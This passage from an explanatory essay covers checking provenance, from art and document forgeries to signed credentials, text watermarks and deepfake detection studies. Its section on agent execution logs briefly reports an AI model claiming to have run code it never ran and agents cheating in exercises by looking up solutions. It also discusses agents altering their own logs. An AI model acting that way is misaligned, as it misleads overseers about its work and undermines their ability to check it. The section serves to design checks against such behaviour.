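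John Drewe forged archival records to make fake paintings appear genuine. From the mid-1980s he sold about 200 paintings by John Myatt, an English artist, as works by Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern painters. He gave the Tate Gallery £20,000 for its archives and gained access as a researcher there and at other London institutions. He then secretly added altered exhibition catalogues and photographs of Myatt's paintings, so buyers who consulted the archives found records that supported his claims. Suspicious specialists helped to expose him, as did his former partner, who gave incriminating papers to the police. A London court convicted Drewe and Myatt in 1999, but police recovered fewer than half the paintings. Other researchers could no longer assume that a catalogue in the archives was the one its gallery had printed.

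### Checking each transfer

These cases suggest a procedure:

1. List every transfer from the maker to the present holder, with dates, and mark the gaps.
2. For each transfer, look for a record that the seller did not supply, and ask who could have altered it.
3. Write down the seller's account at the start, ask about it again later, and treat changes as evidence.

Applied to the Jesus's Wife papyrus, the procedure would have produced something like this:

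| Claimed step | Record offered | Who supplied it | What outside enquiry found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laukamp acquired the papyri in East Germany in 1963 | A remark on the sales contract | The owner | Laukamp lived in West Berlin, and acquaintances knew of no interest in antiquities |
| Berlin Egyptologists examined them in about 1982 | Munro's letter and an unsigned note | The owner | The letter was a forgery, according to DeConick |
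| Laukamp sold them in 1999 | A copy of the contract | The owner | Buyer and seller had been business partners |
| The owner lent the fragment to King | King's own knowledge | King | Not in dispute |

The list has nothing from before 1963. That gap is weak evidence of forgery by itself, because many genuine antiquities have no early paperwork and wars destroyed the records of many genuine paintings. A forged letter is much stronger evidence, because the owner of a genuine item seldom has a reason to forge one. But a dealer may invent a history for a genuine antiquity to hide that it was looted.

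Honest people also misremember, so a change of story needs weighing. Suppose one in ten honest sellers would name a different go-between after an expert rejected the first, and half of dishonest sellers would. A dishonest seller would then be five times as likely as an honest one to change the story, which makes the change evidence of dishonesty. It should count for more if the new go-between cannot answer questions, as Herbert could not.

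Drewe's fraud shows why the second step includes asking who could have altered a record. The best check is to look for other records of the same sale that the seller would not have thought to plant, such as the gallery's accounts or a shipper's invoice. A forger can falsify those too, but has to find each one and keep them all consistent.

### How signed credentials work

Digital files are harder to trace this way because copies are identical and anyone can make them. One response is to attach a signed history to the file when a camera or program creates it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and people usually call the signed records Content Credentials. They work roughly as follows:

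1. The camera or program computes a hash of the content, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
2. It puts the hash into a record with other details, such as the device, the time and any edits.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a known company or device, and an outside service can add a trusted timestamp.
4. If someone edits the file in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.
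5. A checker's software recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks up whether the certificate is still valid.

Canon (2026) announced such a system for news organisations in May 2026, covering two of its professional cameras. The system issues certificates, applies timestamps and lets an organisation verify an image's history from the moment of capture.

A valid credential shows that whoever controlled the key signed this exact file and the statements attached to it. If the galleries had signed their catalogues this way, Drewe could not have altered a page without invalidating the signature. But the statements can still be false or incomplete. A camera may accurately record that it took a photograph at noon, even if it was pointed at a screen showing an AI-generated image.

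Credentials are also easy to lose. They are stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information kept alongside the image, so a screenshot does not include them. Re-saving the file or converting it to another format can also remove them. This can happen by accident, and the resulting copy looks exactly like one that never had a credential.

### Nikon's certificates

A signature is only as reliable as the device that applies it. On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera that added signed credentials. By 4 September the company had confirmed a fault, and it suspended the service.

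The photographer Adam Horshack found a way around the authenticity check in a Nikon camera. Heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that he used the camera's function for combining several exposures into one picture. The camera would sign the combined picture even though it contained an image not captured under the authenticated process. The signature was mathematically correct, so verifying it would have revealed nothing wrong.

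Nikon then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reprints the email to registered users. Revocation was probably the right decision, but it also invalidates the certificates behind photographs that honest users signed, because the certificate alone cannot distinguish them from the false ones. It protects only people whose software checks for revoked certificates, and Nikon does not control that software.

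Nikon confirmed the fault within about a week, partly because Horshack published what he had found, whereas someone who wanted to pass off false photographs would have kept quiet about it.

### How text watermarks work

People copy text without its file, so metadata is of little use for tracing it. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

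A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. Often several words would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather, and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With watermarking, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number instead. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can test whether the word choices match the key more often than chance would explain.

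A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the model has two equally good words at each free choice and always uses the one the key selects. Text from any other source will match the key's selections about half the time.

- With 5 free choices, unmarked text matches every one by luck once in 32 cases.
- With 20, it does so about once in a million.
- If editing spoils 8 of the 20, about 4 of those will still match by luck, making 16 matches in total. Unmarked text does at least that well about once in 170 cases.

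Real systems use more complicated scores, but editing and length affect them in much the same way. Replacing one word can also spoil the test for the next few words, because each choice depends on both the key and the words before it.

The method depends on free choices in wording, and exact text allows few of them. Anthropic points out that nothing can vary after "2 + 2 =", and that code generally carries less of the watermark than other writing. This is a problem for anyone checking AI-generated evidence, because tables of results, programs and formal proofs are all exact text. A checker may easily find a watermark in a paper's introduction but be unable to find one in its data.

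Finding the watermark shows that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was probably involved. It does not distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited or translated. If a scientist writes up genuine measurements in Japanese and has Claude translate the write-up, the English version will carry the watermark. Not finding it shows even less, because the author may have used another company's model or paraphrased the output.

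Users can sometimes avoid the watermark without editing the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with watermarking, but for six of the older ones the watermark may be unreliable if the user changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Anthropic also attaches C2PA credentials to supported files. Anyone can check these credentials, but for now only approved organisations, such as regulators and fact-checkers, can test text for the watermark.

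### What a missing mark is worth

Suppose 40% of AI-generated images still have a readable mark when they reach a checker, and no ordinary photographs do. An ordinary photograph is then only about 1.7 times as likely as an AI image to lack a mark (100% against 60%), so a missing mark is weak evidence that an image is an ordinary photograph. The ratio will be closer to one for images from people trying to deceive, since they can strip the mark or choose a system that never adds it.

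The public may not reason this way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) includes a statement from the bill's author, Senator Becker, that visible labels may lead people to assume unlabelled content is authentic. Becker also says that some marking methods cannot yet withstand file compression, added noise or spoofing, in which someone imitates a mark. Wider marking could therefore make a determined forger's unmarked image more convincing, even while it helps with images that people share carelessly.

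### Marking rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has required providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Organisations that use AI systems must also disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

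A voluntary code sets out how companies can comply. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that signatories commit to using both signed metadata and hidden watermarks, and that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the metadata requirement. Signatories also agree not to intentionally remove existing marks from material their systems transform, as far as technically feasible. Companies may also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce, but the law firm PLMJ notes that these are not enough on their own.

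A fact-checker who doesn't know which system made an image may have to query each company's detector in turn. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common way of directing such queries.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the state rewrote it within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new law, SB 1000, which has been in force since 30 September:

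- It covers any provider of a publicly accessible generative AI system, where the earlier law covered only those with more than a million monthly users.
- Providers must embed hidden marks in images, video and audio, as far as this is technically feasible. The marks must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.
- Providers must offer a free tool for checking the marks, but they no longer have to offer users a visible label.

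Unlike the EU rules, these marking duties do not cover text, so a fabricated laboratory report would not need a mark in California, although a fabricated photograph of a laboratory would. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that a 2025 amendment also set duties for large online platforms from January 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from January 2028.

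Both sets of rules are about whether an AI system made something. If everyone already knows that a paper or test result is AI-generated, a mark labeling it as such doesn't help the checker. The useful history is how the system arrived at the result.

### Logs of what an agent did

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching the web or running programs. Usually the model writes a command, and a separate program executes it and returns the output to the model. The separate program can also record each command, its time and its output in an execution log. A checker can then compare the agent's report of its work with this log, which the model did not write.

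Suppose an agent reports that its program passed all 212 tests. The checker can look in the log for four things:

- a command that ran the tests;
- output showing 212 passes;
- any later changes to the program;
- any changes to the tests themselves.

If the log also includes file hashes, the checker can confirm that the agent delivered the same program it tested. A log would have been enough to refute o3's claims to have run code, since it would have contained no command to run it.

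A log can also show how an agent got a correct answer. Kouremetis had to audit the runs to find the cheating in the cybersecurity exercises, because the scores alone could not have shown it. If an agent looks up a published solution, the log will contain the web request, but somebody still has to read the log and recognise what the request was for.

The log has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. An agent with full control of the computer that stores its log is in the same position as Drewe was at the Tate. Developers can keep the log on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. They can also include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. As with Nikon's cameras, these measures protect a record only after the system has made it. If the recorder misses an action or the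 agent bypasses it, the log will be wrong even though the hash chain is intact.

An outside checker also has to contend with the fact that the developer usually keeps the log, which makes it another document supplied by the seller. If the developer sends the final hash to an independent body as soon as a run ends, it cannot later rewrite the log without detection. But it could still run the task twenty times and send only the hash of the best run. Registering every run before it starts would expose that, but only if the independent body also controls the computers or can otherwise detect unregistered runs.

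## Judging by appearance

When an item has no records, or only records its seller supplied, a checker may have little except its appearance to judge it by. Abraham Bredius accepted the *Emmaus* mainly because of how it looked. People now make similar judgements about photographs, X-rays and bank statements that an AI system may have made or altered, and recent experiments have measured how often those judgements are wrong.

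### What a connoisseur does

A connoisseur compares a picture with the artist's accepted works and with works by the artist's pupils and imitators. *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* (Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated process in which the connoisseur looks, forms an opinion, checks it against other pictures and later returns to the work. The connoisseur checks features such as line, brushwork, handling of light and quality of execution. M. M. van Dantzig tried to make this more systematic with a method called pictology, which breaks a picture down into hundreds of such features.

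Connoisseurs' expectations also affect what they see. Afifi and colleagues point out that specialists usually find a new attribution convincing only if it fits their existing view of the artist's development. Van Meegeren painted the *Emmaus* to fit such a view.

### Goodman's argument

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed van Meegeren in *Languages of Art* (1968), where he asked whether an original and a perfect copy can differ aesthetically for someone who cannot tell them apart by looking. He answered that they can, because a viewer who sees no difference today may learn to see one. Knowing that one is a copy gives the viewer a reason to look for differences, and looking for them trains the viewer to see them.

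Goodman called the pictures that viewers already accept as Vermeers the precedent class. While this class included van Meegeren's forged *Emmaus*, his other forgeries fitted it well. After van Meegeren confessed, people could move his pictures into a class of their own. Goodman wrote that having both classes to compare against made it fairly easy to tell further van Meegerens from Vermeers.

Learning to recognise one forger's pictures may not help with the next forger's. People who know that a picture is fake may find faults in it because they know, so van Meegeren's forgeries looking obvious today is only weak evidence that anyone has become better at spotting fakes. A better test is whether people can tell real pictures from fakes without being told which are which. Even being told does not always change what someone sees. Dirk Hannema, for example, defended the *Emmaus* for decades after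 the trial.

### Evidence photographs

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested people on the kinds of photographs that appear in consumer and insurance disputes, such as photographs of dented cars, mouldy food and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs and had an AI model describe each one. They gave the descriptions to six image generators, which produced 1,200 synthetic counterparts.

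The participants were 136 adults with no forensic training. Each saw ten genuine and ten synthetic images and could not zoom in. They knew that some might be AI-generated and could answer "unsure", which they did 5.4% of the time. Excluding those answers, they were right 64.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they accepted 34.6% of the synthetic images as real and rejected 35.8% of the real ones as synthetic.

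Detection rates varied widely by generator. Participants caught 93.0% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which is no better than guessing.

They made different errors with different types of photograph. They rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts, often citing creases, warped paper or crooked text, which are normal in real receipts. They were too trusting of photographs of damaged electronics, accepting 43.1% of the fakes. A general warning to be more suspicious would therefore probably help with electronics but lead them to reject even more genuine receipts.

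### X-rays and scans

In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience. The radiologists judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones, one at a time, without knowing the proportions. Two general-purpose image models, from OpenAI and Google, made the synthetic X-rays. They generated half from only a text description of a patient's disease, and the other half by using such a description to alter a real X-ray of a healthy person.

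The radiologists caught 56.1% of the X-rays made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those made by altering a real one. An altered X-ray keeps much of the original's anatomy and texture, so the model has less to get wrong. Van Meegeren gained a similar advantage by painting on a seventeenth-century canvas.

Whenever a radiologist had missed one of the altered X-rays, Wang and colleagues later showed it again beside a real X-ray of the same disease and asked which was synthetic. The radiologists chose correctly 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's model and 84.4% for Google's, compared with 50% for guessing.

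This gives Goodman some support, because the same people could use differences they had missed, or had not trusted, when they saw the image alone. But comparing two images is an easier task, because they knew that exactly one was fake and only had to pick the more suspicious one. It also doesn't test whether they would do better on the next unlabelled X-ray. And a checker with one disputed X-ray may not have a suitable genuine one to compare it with.

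Two neuroradiologists were about as accurate as guessing when they tried to tell synthetic MRI scans of pituitary tumours from real ones. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* reports accuracies of 49% and 52% on equal numbers of real and synthetic scans, and both neuroradiologists tended to call every scan real.

The last column of this table gives the likelihood ratio for a verdict of "real", calculated from the error rates in the other two.

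| Who judged what | Fakes accepted | Genuine items rejected | Likelihood ratio of a "real" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, evidence photographs (Tan and colleagues) | 34.6% | 35.8% | 1.9 |
| The same people, fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 51.5% | 35.8% | 1.2 |
| Radiologists, all chest X-rays (Wang and colleagues) | 55.0% | 7.6% | 1.7 |
| The same radiologists, fakes that OpenAI's model made from a real X-ray | 69.8% | 7.6% | 1.3 |
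| Neuroradiologists, MRI scans | about 81% | about 18% | 1.0 |

None of these verdicts would much reassure a checker who already had doubts. A radiologist's verdict of "synthetic" was stronger evidence. Radiologists gave it to 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays and 7.6% of the real ones, a ratio of about 5.9. But four in five of the X-rays in the experiment were synthetic, a far higher share than in normal practice. If one X-ray in a hundred were synthetic, only about one in eighteen of those the radiologists flagged would be synthetic.

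### Edited financial documents

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, studied people who did not know that anything was fake. AI agents edited 47 genuine financial documents from one person, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. They replaced the person's name, address and account numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, but left the layout, dates and amounts unchanged. Three people with underwriting or loan processing experience each reviewed one applicant's documents and wrote down any concerns.

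All the documents were forged. Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 115 were "clear". Only 14 of the 132 (10.6%) mentioned something the editing had caused. In each case it was a mismatch between two numbers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of one statement.

The reviewers also flagged apparent flaws, such as text that seemed cropped and backgrounds that did not match. Ren and colleagues found the same features in the original documents, so none of the reviewers' visual concerns pointed to a real edit. Counting every "suspicious" verdict as a success would have overrated the reviewers.

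The editing tool had accidentally created the mismatched numbers, and the researchers knowingly left them in. A tool that used the same false number throughout would have removed every clue the reviewers found, though the reviewers might have found others. Mismatches between documents were also much harder to notice than mismatches within one. Reviewers reported 9 of the 23 files with an internal mismatch, but only 5 of the 78 whose mismatch was with another file.

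The study had three reviewers and no genuine documents for comparison, so it does not show how well loan professionals do in general or how often they would reject honest applicants. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for a task of up to three hours, and they may not have looked as hard as they would have with a lender's money at stake. The researchers also work for a company that sells document-fraud detection.

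### Expertise, warning and confidence

Experience has not reliably helped experts spot fakes. The largest of the X-ray studies, published in *Radiology* in March 2026, tested 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, according to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?* JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that radiologists with more years of practice did no better than the others.

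The results of Wang and colleagues are less clear. Their figures imply that the radiologist with 4 years of experience missed 88% of the altered X-rays, the one with 13 years missed 49%, and the one with 20 years missed 57%. In the side-by-side test, the two most experienced did best, choosing correctly more than 90% of the time. That could mean experience helps people use a comparison, but four readers are too few to tell.

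Radiologists are trained mostly to recognise disease, and a synthetic X-ray can show a disease convincingly. In the *Radiology* study, radiologists diagnosed the fake X-rays about as accurately as the real ones (roughly 92%). They were applying their expertise as usual, but to identify disease rather than to judge whether the X-rays were real.

Warnings are useful when people would not otherwise think to look for fakes. Particle.news' *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a brief news summary, reports that only 41% of the 17 radiologists suspected synthetic images before being told about them. Once they knew, their average accuracy was about 75%, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. But participants in the study by Tan and colleagues were also warned, and they rejected more than a third of the genuine photographs. None of these studies compared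 warned and unwarned people on the same images while counting both missed fakes and rejected genuine images, so they can't show whether a warning improves judgement or just makes people say "fake" more often.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy, at least for lay people. Tan and colleagues asked participants to rate their certainty from 1 to 7. Accuracy rose from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7, so a checker could reasonably give more weight to a confident answer, though nearly one in five of the most confident answers was wrong. Slower answers were less accurate, probably because people spent longest on the images they found hardest. The fastest fifth of answers, at about 12 seconds, were 72.0% correct, and the slowest fifth, at about two minutes, were 60.6% correct.

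### A real Monet labelled as AI

In May 2026 an anonymous artist known as SHL0MS posted on X a cropped picture of a real Claude Monet painting, one of the *Water Lilies* from about 1915, which hangs in the Neue Pinakothek in Munich. He said he had just generated the picture with AI in Monet's style, and he added the site's "Made with AI" label. He asked people to explain, in as much detail as possible, what made it inferior to a real Monet.

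Lichtenberg (2026) collected some of the replies in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*. People complained of incoherent composition, muddled greens and a lack of depth, and one wrote more than 700 words on the painting's faults. Several deleted their comments after the reveal that it was not AI-generated.

Some viewers did better. The painter Kendric Tonn disagreed that the picture lacked depth and called it "a very credible Monet". The art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised it as a detail from a real late Monet because the brushwork resembled that of his *Agapanthus* in New York. She compared the picture with a particular genuine work, as connoisseurs do, while many others seem to have started from the label and looked for reasons to support it.

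The episode was a prank without a control group. SHL0MS had asked for faults, so people who saw none had little reason to reply. The headline's 6.7 million is also not a count of people who were fooled. But Lichtenberg cites a more careful study with a similar result. In 2024, Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto found that participants rated artworks lower when told that AI had made them.

A list of visual faults, however detailed, is weak evidence if it comes from someone who already believes the item is fake. The loan reviewers made similar comments about cropped text, although nobody had told them to expect forgeries. It is safer to ask examiners for an opinion before telling them what anyone else suspects, and to mix the disputed item with others of known origin.

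### General models as checkers

Tan and colleagues also tested four general-purpose models from late 2025 on their 1,400 photographs: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. None classified a genuine photograph as synthetic, but on average they detected only 44.1% of the fakes, and 5.9% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

Therefore, only a "synthetic" verdict from one of these models was strong evidence. For images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, a "real" verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, coincidentally the same as in the earlier worked example after forgers have learned the test.

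The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% of the time at level 7. This is probably partly because six in seven images were synthetic, so a model that confidently called most images real would often be wrong. The models also gave stock reasons for their answers. In 96% of the cases where GPT-5.1 answered "real", it gave only a general phrase about natural textures or missing AI artefacts.

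Their answers still contained more information than the verdicts alone. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its confidence to score how synthetic an image looked. Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranked a synthetic image above a genuine one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. A checker could catch more fakes by lowering the score at which an image counts as suspicious, but would also reject some genuine photographs.

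People sometimes noticed flaws that the models missed. One synthetic photograph showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently classified it as real, but a participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food like that. The participant was judging whether the scene made sense, which is a different skill from spotting a strange texture.

### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

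Most AI image detectors are smaller models trained on labelled genuine and synthetic images. They may pick up patterns in texture or noise that people cannot see. The three detectors that Tan and colleagues tested did much worse than people. One caught none of the 1,200 synthetic photographs, and the best caught 9.2%.

*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on diagrams and graphs from scientific papers. The study used about 73,000 genuine figures and 151,000 synthetic ones from two generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. Most of the detectors, as released by their developers, labeled nearly everything genuine. AIDE caught the most fakes, 15.3%, and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the genuine figures.

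Hu and colleagues then trained the same nine detectors on scientific figures. This gave the detectors what Goodman thought viewers needed, one set of genuine items and another of known fakes. It worked well for the generator that had made the fakes in the training set:

| Fakes used in training | Nano Banana Pro fakes caught | GPT-image-1.5 fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 83.3% | 48.7% |
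| GPT-image-1.5 | 26.1% | 87.5% |

So the detectors had mostly learned to recognise one generator's images, much as someone might learn to recognise van Meegeren's pictures and still be fooled by another forger's. Training on images from both generators brought the best detector, Effort, to an average of 95.6%. But Hu and colleagues had no third generator to test it on, and the results above suggest it might do much worse on one.

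The detectors also depended on details that are easy to destroy. Light JPEG compression, like that from resaving an image, cut Effort's score from 95.6% to 71.6%. A detector that called every figure fake would score about 67% on this measure, so compression removed most of Effort's advantage over that baseline.

*AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a wider range of academic images, including micrographs and medical scans, with fakes from 25 generators. Average accuracy fell below 50% for eleven of the generators and below 30% for four. Most of the specialised detectors tended to call genuine images fake, the opposite of the error in *SciFigDetect*.

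AIDE had the highest accuracy in that test, 79.5%, but that figure is a poor guide to how useful it was. It scored 44.7% on a second measure, which gives equal weight to genuine and fake images. A detector that gave the same answer every time would get almost exactly the same two scores. Since most of the detectors leaned towards "fake", AIDE was probably calling nearly everything fake, whereas in *SciFigDetect* it had called nearly everything genuine. A checker using a detector therefore needs to measure both of its error rates on images like the one in question, because the kind of error it makes most often can change from one set of images to another.

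General models struggled with academic images too. In Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *THEMIS* (2026), GPT-5 correctly identified 44.3% of the AI-generated panels when it had to choose between several kinds of forgery. In a similar task, Zhang and colleagues asked people to decide whether an image was genuine, partly forged or entirely forged. The participants were right 44.2% of the time, while the best general model, GPT-4.1, was right 66.3% of the time.

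Vendors report much better results. AI or Not (2026), a detector vendor, announced that its product caught every fake X-ray in a set from the *Radiology* study, with 95% accuracy overall. If half of that set was genuine, the detector mistook about one genuine X-ray in ten for a fake. The more important question, which this test leaves open, is whether the detector would do as well on images from a newer generator.

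### Attributing paintings with AI

Some researchers use similar methods to decide who painted a picture. The best-known disagreement concerns the de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Madonna and Child that closely resembles part of Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. In January 2023 Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford and Christopher Brooke of the University of Nottingham announced that it was very probably by Raphael. Their face-recognition system had found a 97% similarity between the two Madonnas. Later that year the Swiss company Art Recognition, whose system compares painting styles, gave an 85% probability that Raphael had not painted it.

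These percentages measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 97% measures how alike the faces are, and a skilled copyist would also have made them alike. If nine in ten good copies matched as closely, the match would favour Raphael over a copyist by at most 1.1 to 1 (100% against 90%). The style comparison bears more directly on whether Raphael painted the picture, but its result depends on which paintings the company chose as examples of Raphael and of other artists.

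Afifi and colleagues built a system to identify paintings by Rubens, which is hard because his assistants painted large parts of many of his pictures. They collected 85 paintings by Rubens and 56 by others, mostly contemporaries such as Anthony van Dyck. They cut the images into small squares and trained five neural networks to classify each square as by Rubens or not. The system averages the scores for a whole painting and classifies it as a Rubens if the average is above 0.608.

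The system correctly classified 12 of only 14 test paintings, or about 85%. Nine of the 14 were by Rubens, so a system that always answered "Rubens" would have scored 64%.

Two of the results show how hard such scores are to use. *Samson and Delilah*, in the National Gallery in London, narrowly passed with a score of 0.655, though Art Recognition's team has questioned or rejected the same picture. *Head of a Young Man*, which most specialists accept as a Rubens, failed with 0.431. Afifi and colleagues kept the accepted attribution, explaining that the system had been trained on few studies of single heads. That explanation is reasonable, but if specialists overrule the system whenever its score conflicts with their view, the scores that match their view add little evidence. The researchers did the work for a company, Art Discovery.

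General-purpose models are no substitute. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested six small models on nearly 40,000 paintings by asking whether each was by a named artist. One model answered no for almost every painting, and another usually answered yes regardless of the artist named. None of the six identified the *Mona Lisa* as a genuine Leonardo.

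Afifi and colleagues' system learned to distinguish Rubens's paintings from those of his contemporaries, many of whom were not trying to pass for him. Its accuracy on their work is weak evidence of how it would handle a modern forger who had studied Rubens and was trying to imitate him. Researchers would need to test it on known Rubens forgeries, preferably by a forger whose work was not in its training data.

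## Checking the content against outside records

Most documents describe people and events that other records also describe. A checker can compare a document with those records, looking for things its supposed author could not have written and things that author would have known but left out. This comparison needs only the text, so it works even on a photocopy. A forger has to know the history at least as well as the checker does to prepare for it.

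### Satraps in Rome

The Donation of Constantine was supposedly a decree in which the Roman emperor Constantine gave Pope Sylvester and his successors power over Rome, Italy and the western provinces. At least ten popes cited it. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla compared its wording with what he knew of Latin and Roman government. In *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922 translation), he objects that the emperor issues the decree together with his "satraps". Satraps were Persian governors, and Valla had never read of one in a Roman council or province. The decree also lists Constantinople among the chief seats of the Church, although later in the text the emperor is still planning to build the city.

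Valla had a reason to want the decree to be false, because he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope over Italian territory. His motive matters less than a connoisseur's would, because anyone who reads Latin can check his examples. Nicholas of Cusa had reached the same conclusion about seven years earlier, using some of the same arguments, and *Reginald Pecock and Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (2019) describes how Pecock, working independently in England, also showed that the decree was a forgery.

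### The Hitler Diaries

In April 1982, two journalists from the West German magazine *Stern* visited the Federal Archives and showed Josef Henke, the archivist responsible for Nazi Party records, several loose sheets that seemed to be in Adolf Hitler's handwriting. As Henke recounts in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, they did not tell him where the sheets came from or that the same collection included diaries. *Stern* reporter Gerd Heidemann was getting the material from Konrad Kujau, a forger who posed as an antiques dealer.

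Henke had only a few scattered pages, with almost no history to check, so he recommended testing the handwriting, paper and ink. A state police laboratory received four of the documents, along with genuine Hitler autographs from the archive. In May 1982 it concluded that the writing seemed to be Hitler's, and an American and a Swiss expert agreed.

Kujau had also forged some of the samples that examiners used for comparison, according to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* (2023). Since the archive had supplied genuine samples, the forged ones probably came through *Stern*. The collector Fritz Stiefel had already made the same mistake. When Kujau showed him the first diary, he compared it with supposed Hitler manuscripts that he had been buying from Kujau for years.

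The paper tests took longer. Nine documents went to the federal police in July 1982. On 28 March 1983 Henke, his colleague Klaus Oldenhage and Heidemann visited the laboratory, where the examiner told them that at least one sheet might contain a whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime. The examiner wanted a paper chemist's opinion before deciding. *Stern* announced on 22 April, without waiting for that opinion, that it had sixty volumes of Hitler's diaries, and three days later it presented them to more than 200 journalists.

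DW reports that experts from the Federal Archives had confirmed the first diaries as authentic, but Henke says the archive first learned of any diaries from the April announcement. He had an institution to defend, but he wrote within two years of the events and gives dates for each test, so his version seems more reliable.

### What the archivists found

After the press conference, Henke insisted on seeing whole volumes, and *Stern* let him choose three. He and Oldenhage worked separately so that neither would influence the other. Henke checked the historical background, and Oldenhage checked the details.

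The archivists found that an ordinary newspaper reader would have known almost everything in the entries. The diarist usually mentioned a law on the day the government issued it, without saying how it had come about. He left out many decisive events and included none of the secret state business that historians had since learned about from the archives. He also never corrected a word in more than twelve years of entries, although Hitler disliked writing.

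This made the archivists suspicious but did not prove forgery, so they looked for definite errors:

- On 9 January 1934 the diarist describes trying to stop President Hindenburg from sparing Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutchman whom the Nazis held responsible for the Reichstag fire. Government records show that Hindenburg had already rejected the plea for mercy three days earlier.
- On 19 January 1934 he mentions a law that the government never issued.
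- On 22 June 1934 he gives the justice minister a title that did not become official until October.

Some officials at the Interior Ministry were still not convinced. *Stern* sent four more volumes, and within hours the archivists had identified Kujau's main sources as the Nazi Party newspaper *Völkischer Beobachter* and Max Domarus's post-war collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations. The diaries covered the events that Domarus had selected, often in the same words, and repeated many of the mistakes in both publications.

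Kujau also made his own mistakes. Domarus had correctly printed a telegram from August 1937 in which Hitler congratulated Franz Ritter von Epp on the fiftieth anniversary of joining the army. In the diary, von Epp congratulates Hitler, which is impossible because Hitler was only 48 at the time.

The archive announced on 6 May 1983 that the diaries were forgeries. Laboratories had also found that the paper, bindings and ink did not come from the 1930s or early 1940s. Henke admitted that the work had not been difficult and thought any historian of the period could have done it. *Stern* had such historians on its staff, but reporters and managers kept them out of the project. Secrecy protected the magazine's exclusive story, but it also meant that outside examiners saw the well-forged handwriting and hardly any of the content, which Kujau had forged poorly.

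The publisher kept most of the volumes locked away for another forty years. After the broadcaster NDR put the text online in 2023, GHWK Berlin's *Kujau's Hitler and the Wannsee Conference* compared two entries from January 1942 with the minutes of the meeting at which Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. Kujau reworked whole phrases from the minutes so that they no longer described murder. He also changed the estimated number of Jews in Europe from over 11 million to "over 10 million", apparently to disguise his source. The minutes were secret in 1942, so a checker looking only for inside knowledge might have found this entry convincing. The borrowed phrases show that Kujau took that knowledge from a document historians had already found.

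### Confirming the exemplars

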